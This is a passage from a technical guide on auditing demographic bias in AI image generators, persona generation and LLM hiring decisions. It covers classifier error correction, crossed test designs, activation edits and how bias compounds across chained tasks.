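Wu and colleagues got a very different result from the same version, with the more common gender accounting for about 92% of the pictures for an average occupation. The two groups used different prompts, but the results probably differ mainly because Li and colleagues combined the pictures from all their prompts before computing the score. Occupations pictured with only men then cancel out occupations pictured with only women. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging the distances.

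More recent audits have to divide a limited number of pictures among systems, prompts and repetitions. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 51,300 pictures from 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Its prompts combine 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations, and further prompts leave out one of the three to show what each system fills in. That is five pictures per prompt from each system. If all five show men, the true share of women could still be as high as 45%, so the design can support conclusions only about many prompts together.

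*GLEaN* (2026) uses more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts, enough to estimate any group's share to within about three percentage points. It also blends the pictures for each prompt into one portrait to help the public understand the result. A blended face shows the average person but not how much the people vary, so it should be presented alongside the shares rather than replace them.

Two other audits compare generated pictures with official statistics. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) puts an occupation, a place or a surname in the prompt. It then compares the pictures with the racial mix expected for that occupation, place or surname from U.S. census data, instead of using one national mix for every prompt. The researchers tried this on three models, mainly to test the method.

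*BAFIS* (2026) compares English and German prompts for occupations. Gender bias was greater with the English prompts, but ethnic bias was greater with the German ones, so an audit in one language can't replace an audit in the other. The paper's comparison with German employment statistics is approximate, because the official occupational groups don't correspond directly to the 151 occupations in the prompts.

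### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose a classifier recognises 97% of women but labels 10% of men as women, and a model draws women in 30% of its pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures, the classifier labels 291 of the 300 women as women. It also labels 70 of the 700 men as women, so the measured share of women is 36.1%.

If p is the true share of women, a the fraction of women it recognises, and b the fraction of men it labels as women, the measured share m is

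m = a·p + b·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − b)/(a − b) = (0.361 − 0.10)/(0.97 − 0.10) = 0.30.

This classifier overstates the share of women when the true share is below 77% and understates it above that. If a model never drew women, the classifier would still report about 10% women. The errors also make changes look smaller, so a real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 8.7.

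The correction widens the interval. With 400 pictures, the measured 36.1% has a margin of error of 4.7 points, and dividing by a − b raises that to 5.4. If the evaluator also estimated a and b from only 200 women and 200 men, the margin grows to about 6.4 points, and the interval is 24% to 36%.

A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show how much it will distort the measured proportions. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, compared automatic classifiers with human labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. By the human count, women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier that was about 97% accurate on average gave 61.0%, and correcting for its errors raised that to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with 86% accuracy, gave 53.2%, which would have made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

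The better classifier's gap of 3.2 points is 5% of the true share. Earlier researchers had claimed improvements in fairness of 0.32% to 2.35%, which are smaller than the error Teo and colleagues measured. Some of those improvements may be real, but the classifiers weren't accurate enough to establish them.

Balestri didn't correct the DeepFace labels, but the extreme gender results provide a partial check on them. DeepFace labelled only 0.8% of GPT's pictures of "a human being" as women, so it can't have mislabelled many more than 0.8% of the men in those pictures as women. DeepFace labelled nobody in Gemini's pictures as Black, but this doesn't show that it would have recognised a Black person if Gemini had drawn one.

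### The classifier has a shift of its own

The correction needs values for a and b, and evaluators usually get these from labelled photographs. Generated pictures may have smoother skin, dramatic lighting or a painted style, and the classifier may make more mistakes on them. This is a distributional shift between the pictures developers tested the classifier on and the pictures it has to label.

If the classifier in the earlier example mislabelled 15% of the men in generated pictures instead of 10%, the measured share would be 39.6%. Correcting it with the old error rates would give 34%, which is still four points too high.

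Teo and colleagues found that error rates from photographs worked well for correcting results on the pictures in their study, but the conditions were favourable. Both face generators were trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the error rates came from real photographs of the same kind. They may work less well on pictures that have less in common with celebrity portraits, such as a watercolour of a surgeon in a mask.

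Other classifiers do lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues found that the F1 scores of several image-safety classifiers fell by more than 0.2 on data from another source. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines false alarms with misses. Li and colleagues built their own labeller for gender, age and race, partly because the commercial models they tried always refused to judge these traits in pictures of people. Its F1 score was 0.869, but the correction needs the two error rates separately.

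The safest check uses the generated pictures themselves. An evaluator draws a random sample from those the classifier labelled "woman" and another from those it labelled "man", and has people label both. If v is the share of women in the first sample and w the share in the second, then

p = m·v + (1 − m)·w.

In the first example, 291 of the 361 "women" really are women, so v is about 81%, and 9 of the 639 "men" are women, so w is about 1.4%. The formula gives 30% again without any photographs. The evaluator has to repeat the check for each model and type of prompt, because v and w change with the mix of people in the pictures.

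### Are these the right categories?

A face classifier can't detect anyone's gender identity or ancestry, and an invented person in a picture has neither. Its label is at best a guess about how viewers would perceive the person. Perception is still worth measuring because it is what matters to a child who looks through 20 pictures of doctors and sees only men. Reports should say "perceived as a woman" at least once, and should not use such labels to make claims about identity. A classifier with only two gender labels also can't count non-binary people.

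Race is harder to measure because the categories vary. OpenAI used seven, Li and colleagues used five, and the two classifiers that Wu and colleagues ran often disagreed with each other. One alternative is to measure skin tone directly. Balestri estimated the colour of the light from the background, excluded the eyes, lips and eyebrows, and matched the remaining skin to three scales, including the ten-step Monk scale.

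Measuring skin tone and measuring race can give different results about which model's people are more varied. The people Gemini generated had darker skin on average than GPT's, yet DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black and none of Gemini's. Skin tone is also hard to measure reliably. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds changed the apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, and notes that blush on women's faces made their skin register as darker. Skin tone can't replace race, since people of the same skin tone may belong to different racial groups. It is therefore sensible to report both, as OpenAI does.

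Labellers can also use an "unclear" category. If they label 60 of 100 people as women, 30 as men and 10 as unclear, the evaluator can report that between 60% and 70% appear to be women. The range shows whether a finding depends on how the unclear faces are classified. Uncertain labels are a good reason to distrust a difference between 52% and 48%, but no reasonable way of classifying unclear faces would balance GPT's results for "a human being", which were 99% men.

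### Personas with the attributes written out

Measuring personas in text does not require a face classifier, because the evaluator can ask the model to state each persona's attributes. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models the same 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test. For each set, the model invented a matching person and stated eight attributes, including gender, race and political orientation. Each model repeated the exercise ten times.

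| | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2024, so the shares may not apply to current models. But every model received the same answers, so the differences between rows come from the models. Those differences are also stable, since none of these shares had a standard deviation above three points across the ten repetitions.

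Which people a model produces depends as much on the request as on the model. White people made up 99.0% of GPT-4o's personas here, but only 26.8% when Janowicz and colleagues asked it for a representative group of people in Los Angeles. An evaluator who tested only one of these requests would badly misjudge how the model responds to the other.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the test answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29.2% to 88.8% for GPT-4o and from 3.2% to 96.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 70B produced more men. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and warn that the pattern may reflect harmful stereotypes. Checks on individual outputs would miss this association.

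### Different people, the same answers

A researcher can avoid skewed demographics by assigning each persona's attributes instead of letting the model choose them. The group then has exactly the intended demographic shares, but its members may still answer alike. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with up to 26 kinds of attribute, and had every persona answer a 44-question personality test. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

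Each set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, and the researchers use three measures to describe how the points spread out:

- Coverage is the share of human neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. A neighbourhood is a sphere around one person's answers, sized like the spheres in *DIG In*.
- Uniformity is the Hopkins statistic, H = Σu/(Σu + Σw). Here u is the distance from a random location to the nearest persona, and w is the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. Random scatter gives about 0.5, tight clusters push H towards 1, and a regular grid pushes it towards 0.
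- Complexity is the number of dimensions in which nearby personas vary, estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line, which has one dimension, and quadruples it on a flat surface, which has two.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
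| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

MiniMax-M2-Her shows why the measures need to be read together. Its personas are evenly spread and more complex than the humans, but they cover only 6% of the human neighbourhoods, so most of their variety lies outside the range of real answers.

CoSER-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training for role-play, and that training reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Its personas chose the middle option in 83.7% of their answers. Measured by the Hill number of order 2, they used the equivalent of 1.36 of the five options per question on average, compared with 3.69 for humans. Adding more personas hardly helped any of the models.

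The models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. In every model with a correlation above 0.9 between assigned and measured traits, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues compare this with a convention under which a difference of two is "huge". That comparison is too harsh, because the convention comes from ordinary groups of people, not people selected for high or low scores. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about four standard deviations. The models still exceed that, but assigning traits as low, neutral or high probably accounts for some of the exaggeration and clustering.

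Most of the models are open, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the extent of collapse in the largest systems remains uncertain. Anyone using invented survey respondents should still compare their answers with those of real people, even if the invented group's demographics match the census exactly.

### Combinations of attributes

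Correct shares for each attribute can also hide skewed combinations. Suppose the publisher wants half its doctors to be women and half to have darker skin, and the model draws these 100 people:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Women | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The totals for gender and skin tone both meet the target, but 90 of the 100 doctors are lighter-skinned men or darker-skinned women. The totals would be the same with 25 doctors in each combination of gender and skin tone. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.40, although it is zero for gender alone and for skin tone alone.

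OpenAI's card for 4o image generation gives figures of 21% women and 19% Black people for pictures of individuals, but no combined figures. Black women could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 19% of the pictures, and would make up about 4% if the two attributes were unrelated. In general, if women make up a share r of the pictures and Black people a share c, the share of Black women can lie anywhere from the larger of 0 and r + c − 1 to the smaller of r and c.

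The personas in *The Personality Trap* may include almost no gay men or lesbians. Non-binary people and LGBTQ+ people each made up 3.22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas, and 29.2% and 29.9% of GPT-4o's. The similar shares suggest that nearly all the LGBTQ+ personas were non-binary, although they could also come from the way the researchers grouped the answers. A table of gender against sexual orientation would show which explanation is right.

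Classifier errors can make a model's outputs look skewed when they aren't. Balestri cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial gender classifiers made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The vendors later narrowed those gaps, but any classifier with uneven error rates can distort the results in the same way. If a model draws 25 people in each combination of gender and skin tone, and the classifier labels 30% of the darker-skinned women as men, the evaluator will count about 17 darker-skinned women and 33 darker-skinned men. The evaluator therefore needs the classifier's error rate for each combination.

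The number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders, seven racial groups and four age groups make 56, so 400 pictures leave an average of about seven for each. It is better to choose a few important combinations in advance and generate enough pictures to measure them well.

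## Testing whether a safeguard holds when the context changes

If a company adds an anti-bias instruction to its prompts and then measures equal results for men and women, it has tested the instruction in only one context, usually a short and tidy one. To find out whether the safeguard would also work in real use, an evaluator has to vary both whether the safeguard is on and how realistic the context is.

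Researchers have studied whether safeguards hold across contexts most closely in hiring. The outputs are "yes" and "no", so researchers can count them without an attribute classifier. The usual reference is also simple, since it only requires that two candidates with the same résumé be equally likely to get an interview.

### The crossed design

Suppose an employer measures the gap in interview rates between two groups of equally qualified candidates. With an anti-bias instruction in the prompt, the gap is 1 percentage point for bare résumés and 10 points once the prompt also describes the company. The instruction may have stopped working, or it may still be reducing a gap that the company description widened. To tell which, the employer also needs to measure the gap without the instruction, both with and without the company description.

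| Gap in interview rates, in points | Bare résumé | With company details |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on | 1 | 10 |
| Instruction off, case A | 6 | 16 |
| Instruction off, case B | 6 | 10 |

In case A, the instruction removes 5 points from the gap for bare résumés and 6 points with company details. It works about as well as before, but the context has added more bias than it can remove. In case B, it removes 5 points and then nothing, so the employer could delete it from the realistic prompt without making the gap any worse. If g is the gap in each condition, the interaction is the difference between the two reductions:

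interaction = [g(off, realistic) − g(on, realistic)] − [g(off, simple) − g(on, simple)].

It is 1 in case A and −5 in case B. Candidates face the same 10-point gap in both.

An interaction is harder to measure than a gap because it combines four gaps, each with its own error. If the four gaps are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single gap, so the evaluator needs four times as many candidates to measure it as precisely as a single gap. Using the same résumés in all four conditions usually reduces the error.

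Researchers can cross more than two factors. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines every name with every résumé and every prompt, including prompts that ask for reasons or tell the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. That takes roughly 180,000 queries per model, whereas most employers could run a two-by-two test.

### Changing only the name

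In a paired test, the evaluator submits the same résumé twice and changes only one signal, such as the candidate's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs, using real American job postings and distinctively Black or White names.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. If names made no difference, the split pairs would fall each way about equally often. McNemar's test checks this. With b and c for the two counts of split pairs,

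χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The number of split pairs matters as well as their direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name can affect individual candidates' scores in no consistent direction, so the gains and losses cancel in the average gap. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B split 15% of its pairs, but the gap was only 3 points. An evaluator can interpret that 15% by also swapping names within a racial group. If exchanging one White name for another split 12% of pairs, most of the instability would not be due to race.

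Some tests also include a neutral version. *HALF* (2025) uses 500 job-candidate pairs and seven versions of each résumé, one without demographic details and six that state a gender and an ethnicity. The neutral version can show whether a gap comes from favouring one group or from marking down the other. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit statements of gender or background affected decisions more than implicit cues such as names, so a test that uses only names may understate the gap for candidates who mention their background.

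### Adding a real employer

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) adds the details of a real employer to instructions that had worked in simple tests. The study used 120 real information technology résumés, leaving out nine very long ones in most tests, and gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. It tested four open models and several commercial ones, all now at least a year old.

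Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. A short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
2. A warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them.
3. A request to check for hidden assumptions and for job requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups.
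4. Several paragraphs on fairness, which warn that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

The realistic prompts named a company, such as Meta, and included text about its culture from its careers page. Some also included an instruction to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. This was slightly inconsistent with the figures in the same passage, which were ten interviews for more than 200 applications, or under 5%.

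The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, averaged over the four instructions. The models answered only "yes" or "no".

| Gap in points | Simple context | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
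| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |

When the prompts included details about Meta, all seven models favoured Black candidates. They also favoured women over men on average, usually by a smaller margin. The pattern persisted in the commercial models after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity-minded passages taken from Meta's careers page. It also appeared when the prompts used text from Palantir and a job in Texas.

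No instruction was best for every model. For Mistral, the second instruction left a gap of 4 points, while the others left gaps of 13 to 15. For Gemini, the second left a gap of 11 points and the third left a gap of 5. An employer who chose an instruction by testing only Mistral would have made a poor choice for Gemini.

The answer format also mattered. Karvonen and Marks report that the bias disappeared when the models gave brief reasons before deciding, then returned under the top-10% rule. Their raw results match this for Gemini, whose gap was 0.2 points with reasons and 7.2 once they added the rule. They match it less well for GPT-4o, whose gap was 3.8 points with reasons and 4.6 with the rule.

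The gap may have grown with Meta's details partly because selection became stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple context and 40% with Meta's details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a slight preference changes few decisions because few candidates are near the cut-off. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a name shifts the score by a small fixed amount, the lower acceptance rate would raise Mistral's gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5. The measured gap was 11.6 points, so most of the increase needs another explanation. For Gemma-2 27B, whose gap grew much less, the same calculation accounts for about half of the increase.

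The gap for each instruction is noisy because it comes from only about 220 to 240 pairs. If 15% of the pairs split, the margin of error is about 5 points. Averaging over four instructions reduces the noise less than the published error bars imply, because the error bars assume independent results, but all four instructions were tested on the same résumés. Gaps of 10 to 12 points are still convincing, but Gemma-2's 2.1-point gap could be due to chance.

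Karvonen and Marks also report results only with an instruction in place, so their experiment lacks half of the crossed design. Their results show that an instruction that looks sufficient in a simple test can leave a large gap in a realistic one. But we don't know how large the gap would have been without the instruction, so the results can't distinguish case A from case B.

### Reasons that leave out race

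The simple check of reading a model's reasons did not catch this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender as a factor.

In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. It noted the military background and long experience of both, but described Williams's skills as transferable and cited Baker's lack of modern technology experience as a reason for doubt. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

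Models differ in how often they mention such factors. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for attributes that change decisions without appearing as a justification. For one concept related to race, GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. A mention doesn't show that the model gave the factor as a reason, because Grok sometimes mentioned a demographic factor only to call it irrelevant. Comparing paired decisions is therefore more reliable than reading the models' stated reasons.

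Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily remove signals of race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised résumés, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. With Meta's details in the prompt, the four open models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 2 to 8 points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. Their best evidence that race was involved is that an edit built from other racial signals shrank this gap too.

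### Editing the signal inside the model

That edit changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks built it from a separate collection of invented scenarios:

1. Group means: run the model on scenarios about White people and on scenarios about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
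2. Direction: subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length one. Call this direction u.
3. Midpoint: find where each group's average lies along u, and take the point halfway between them, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Shifted projection: for every new activation v, replace its position along u with the midpoint, v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the group averages lie at 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4, and its components at right angles to the direction don't change. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer and token. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

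With Meta's details in the prompt, the edit reduced the average race gap in all four open models to between 0.2 and 0.6 points in either direction. Karvonen and Marks summarise their results as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. Those limits hold for averages over the four instructions but not for every instruction. With the third, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, though some of that may be chance because there were so few pairs.

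As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient. The model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, higher than the 58.6% that Black candidates had before the edit, and closing the race gap alone wouldn't raise it that far. An employer would have to recheck its hiring standard and would need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

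### When a fairness instruction backfires

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had worse results with both instructions and edits in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 jobs. Each applicant's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

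The BiasScore is the standard deviation of a model's yes-or-no decisions for four groups with the same qualifications, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the model always treats the four groups alike and 50 if it always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

| Gemma 2B | Admissions: BiasScore | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: BiasScore | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
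| No instruction | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| "Do not discriminate" | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
| The same, "illegal and unethical" | 23.1 | 42% | 20.6 | 28% |
| "Very important" not to consider race | 5.5 | 4% | 0.0 | 0% |
| No support for affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |

The model produced the zeros by rejecting everyone, so they aren't evidence of fairness. Llama, by contrast, often accepted nearly everyone. Any report of the gap should therefore include acceptance rates.

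Nguyen and Tan also tried editing the models' activations. They searched for a part of the activations, 500 dimensions in Gemma's case, where swapping the values between two applicants would affect the decision as if their names had been swapped. They then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average over all races. Gemma's BiasScore fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

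An edit learned from admissions also worked on hiring, where it cut the score from 7.3 to 2.7 in a separate test. It failed when the applicant's profile changed from a sentence to a bulleted list. The score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the share of applicants accepted also fell, from 41% to under 4%. The format may not be the only reason, because the list version also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%.

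### Why the edits transferred differently

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one edit carried over to new prompts and the other didn't. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, built their edit from varied scenarios, and changed one direction per attribute at every layer. Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, learned a much larger part of the activations from one template, and changed it at a single layer. I suspect the variety of scenarios mattered most, but this is speculation because nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

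The direction of the bias also differed. In Nguyen and Tan's study, the Gemma model favoured White and Asian applicants. They deliberately looked for prompts that produced racial differences, so the gaps they found don't show how common such bias is.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether safeguards hold when the context changes. In *BiasGym* (2025), an internal edit cut Mistral-7B's bias score from 0.51 to 0.05 on data unlike that used to make the edit. A plain instruction raised the score to 0.60, but an instruction with an explanation cut it to 0.09. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that removing certain internal features substantially reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones. Karvonen and Marks tested only technology jobs, so their edit may not work for warehouse jobs.

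Later studies have partly replicated the direction of Karvonen and Marks' result. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the same résumés, and every gender or racial bias they flagged in hiring favoured women or Black candidates. The gaps were only 3 to 5 points, perhaps because the models reasoned before answering. In all 13 models they tested that were released since 2024, Gao and colleagues found either no significant racial gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favour of Black candidates.

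Neither study changed the context as Karvonen and Marks did, by adding details about the employer. Arcuschin and colleagues varied the candidates' attributes for a single job description, and Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt with no anti-bias instruction and no text about company culture. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' study. This result is encouraging, but several older models also looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added the employer's details.

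### A location in the user's profile

Context can also come from text that users never see. Chatbots often receive a user's location along with the request, so that a question about the weather gets a local answer. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested whether the location also affects answers to requests that have nothing to do with place. The study combined 100 open-ended prompts with each of 193 countries. When the user's location was given as Kiribati, for example, Qwen3-8B answered a request for a metaphor about time with one about a tide in Kiribati.

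The table shows how often the answers referred to the user's location. Col and Chan put the location in a profile block before the request, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or in both.

| | Both | Profile block | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
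| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. Col and Chan describe Llama's highest rate as 793 times its baseline, but that baseline is only 8 answers out of 19,300, so chance could easily halve or double the ratio. Chance has less effect on the absolute increase, which is almost 32 percentage points. Llama's reported rate of 22.3% for the profile block is doubtful, because Col and Chan count 1,714 such answers, which would be 8.9% of 19,300.

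When the country was replaced with "Unknown", 0.5% to 2.9% of Llama's answers still contained references, including one to "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan conclude that the profile format has an effect of its own. But their system prompt also told the model to avoid being generic, which may itself encourage local detail. A further control could keep that instruction and leave out any mention of a location.

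A local reference isn't necessarily a fault, and some users may like it. But an evaluator who tests a chatbot without a user profile will miss the shift between users in different countries. The effect also varied by region, with Claude's rate of local references 42% to 62% above its own average for countries in Oceania and 20% to 25% below it for countries in Asia. Col and Chan tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning two of the models. Llama hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B referred to the location more often than before.

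### The same content in another language

A safeguard may also be used in a language it wasn't tested in. *Discrimination by LLMs* found generally consistent patterns of bias across languages. Arcuschin and colleagues, adapting an earlier study of GPT-3.5-turbo, found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a bias can be about the same size in two languages but statistically significant in only one. Comparing the sizes of the biases is more informative than counting the significant ones.

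Guardrails, programs that score a request or answer for harm and block it above a threshold, need a separate test. The evaluator can take texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, have them professionally translated, and compare the guardrail's scores for each text across languages. A second translator should check that the translations keep the original meaning and tone, because changes in either could also change the scores.

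The threshold determines whether a difference in scores matters. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything above 0.5, and translation into Swahili raises every score by 0.1. A harmless answer that scored 0.05 in English still gets through, but one that scored 0.45 doesn't. If the guardrail blocks 2% of harmless answers in English and 9% in Swahili, Swahili speakers lose harmless answers at more than four times the rate. The evaluator should report wrongful blocks and missed violations for each language, as well as the average difference in scores.

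### Choosing the contexts

Real use is the best source of test contexts. An employer can randomly sample its own job adverts and prompts, remove private details, and make sure the sample covers its main job types, answer formats and languages. The evaluator should also run extra tests on rare contexts with serious consequences, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary use.

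The people who tune a safeguard shouldn't see every context it will be tested in. If an employer has 40 contexts, the team that writes the instruction might work with 25 while the evaluator keeps back the other 15. The evaluator should hold back whole adverts, templates or languages, because holding back only some résumés would test the instruction on new candidates in familiar contexts. Once the team has seen a failure and fixed it, that context is no longer a fair test, and the evaluator needs a new one.

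The evaluator also has to define a pass before running the test. Requiring the whole 95% interval for the gap to lie within a chosen limit, such as 2 points either way, is better than requiring "no significant difference", which a small enough test will almost always find. If 10% of pairs split, a margin of error of 1 point requires about 3,800 pairs in each context, far more than the 222 used for many of Karvonen and Marks' figures.

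### What a pass leaves open

If a safeguard passes in each of 30 contexts drawn at random from real use, it could still fail in up to about 10% of contexts, by the same 3/n rule that applies to pictures. Testing more résumés in the same 30 contexts wouldn't lower that figure. The limit also applies only to the kind of use the sample came from, so it may not hold for a new type of job or a new language.

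Equal outputs don't show that a model has stopped tracking race. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the internal difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Adding that difference back at a sensitive layer could reverse nearly all the targeted decisions. Because they amplified the difference by up to 40 times, the experiment shows that it can affect decisions but doesn't show that it does in normal use.

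Their other test needed no access to the model's internals. They had a second language model repeatedly revise the prompt, and it found wording that produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even without an explicit request for biased decisions. Because that wording came from a deliberate search, the test shows that the safeguard fails in some contexts but doesn't estimate how often an applicant would encounter one.

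## Testing chains of tasks

Testing one request at a time does not cover products that use several requests in a row. A publisher might have a model invent characters, shortlist some for stories, and choose the leads from the shortlist. In such a chain, a shift too small to notice at any one step can be large by the end.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the publisher wants half its characters to be men and generates 100,000 characters over a year. The model makes slightly too many men, then selects men slightly more often than women in each of two rounds of selection.

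| | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of characters | 55,000 | 45,000 | 55.0% |
| Shortlist (12% of men, 10% of women) | 6,600 | 4,500 | 59.5% |
| Leads (12% of shortlisted men, 10% of women) | 792 | 450 | 63.8% |

Each selection multiplies the odds that a character is a man by the ratio of the selection rate for men to the rate for women. The odds start at 55 to 45, or 1.22. Two selections with a ratio of 1.2 raise them to 1.76, which means that 63.8% of the selected characters are men.

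A common check in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection looks suspect if one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If two successive selections each choose 12% of the men and 10% of the women, both pass, because 10% is 83% of 12%. But after both selections, 1.44% of the men and 1% of the women become leads, a ratio of 69%, which fails. To keep the final ratio at 80%, two selections with equal ratios would each need a ratio of about 89%, and five would each need about 96%.

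A significance test on a single step would probably miss the problem too. An evaluator needs about 3,800 men and 3,800 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 10%, so a test with a few hundred of each will usually miss it.

Biases at different steps can also cancel out. If the last selection had favoured women by the same ratio, 55% of the leads would have been men, the same as in the pool. An evaluator who finds one biased step therefore can't conclude from that alone that it makes the chain's final result more biased.

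### What the theory proves

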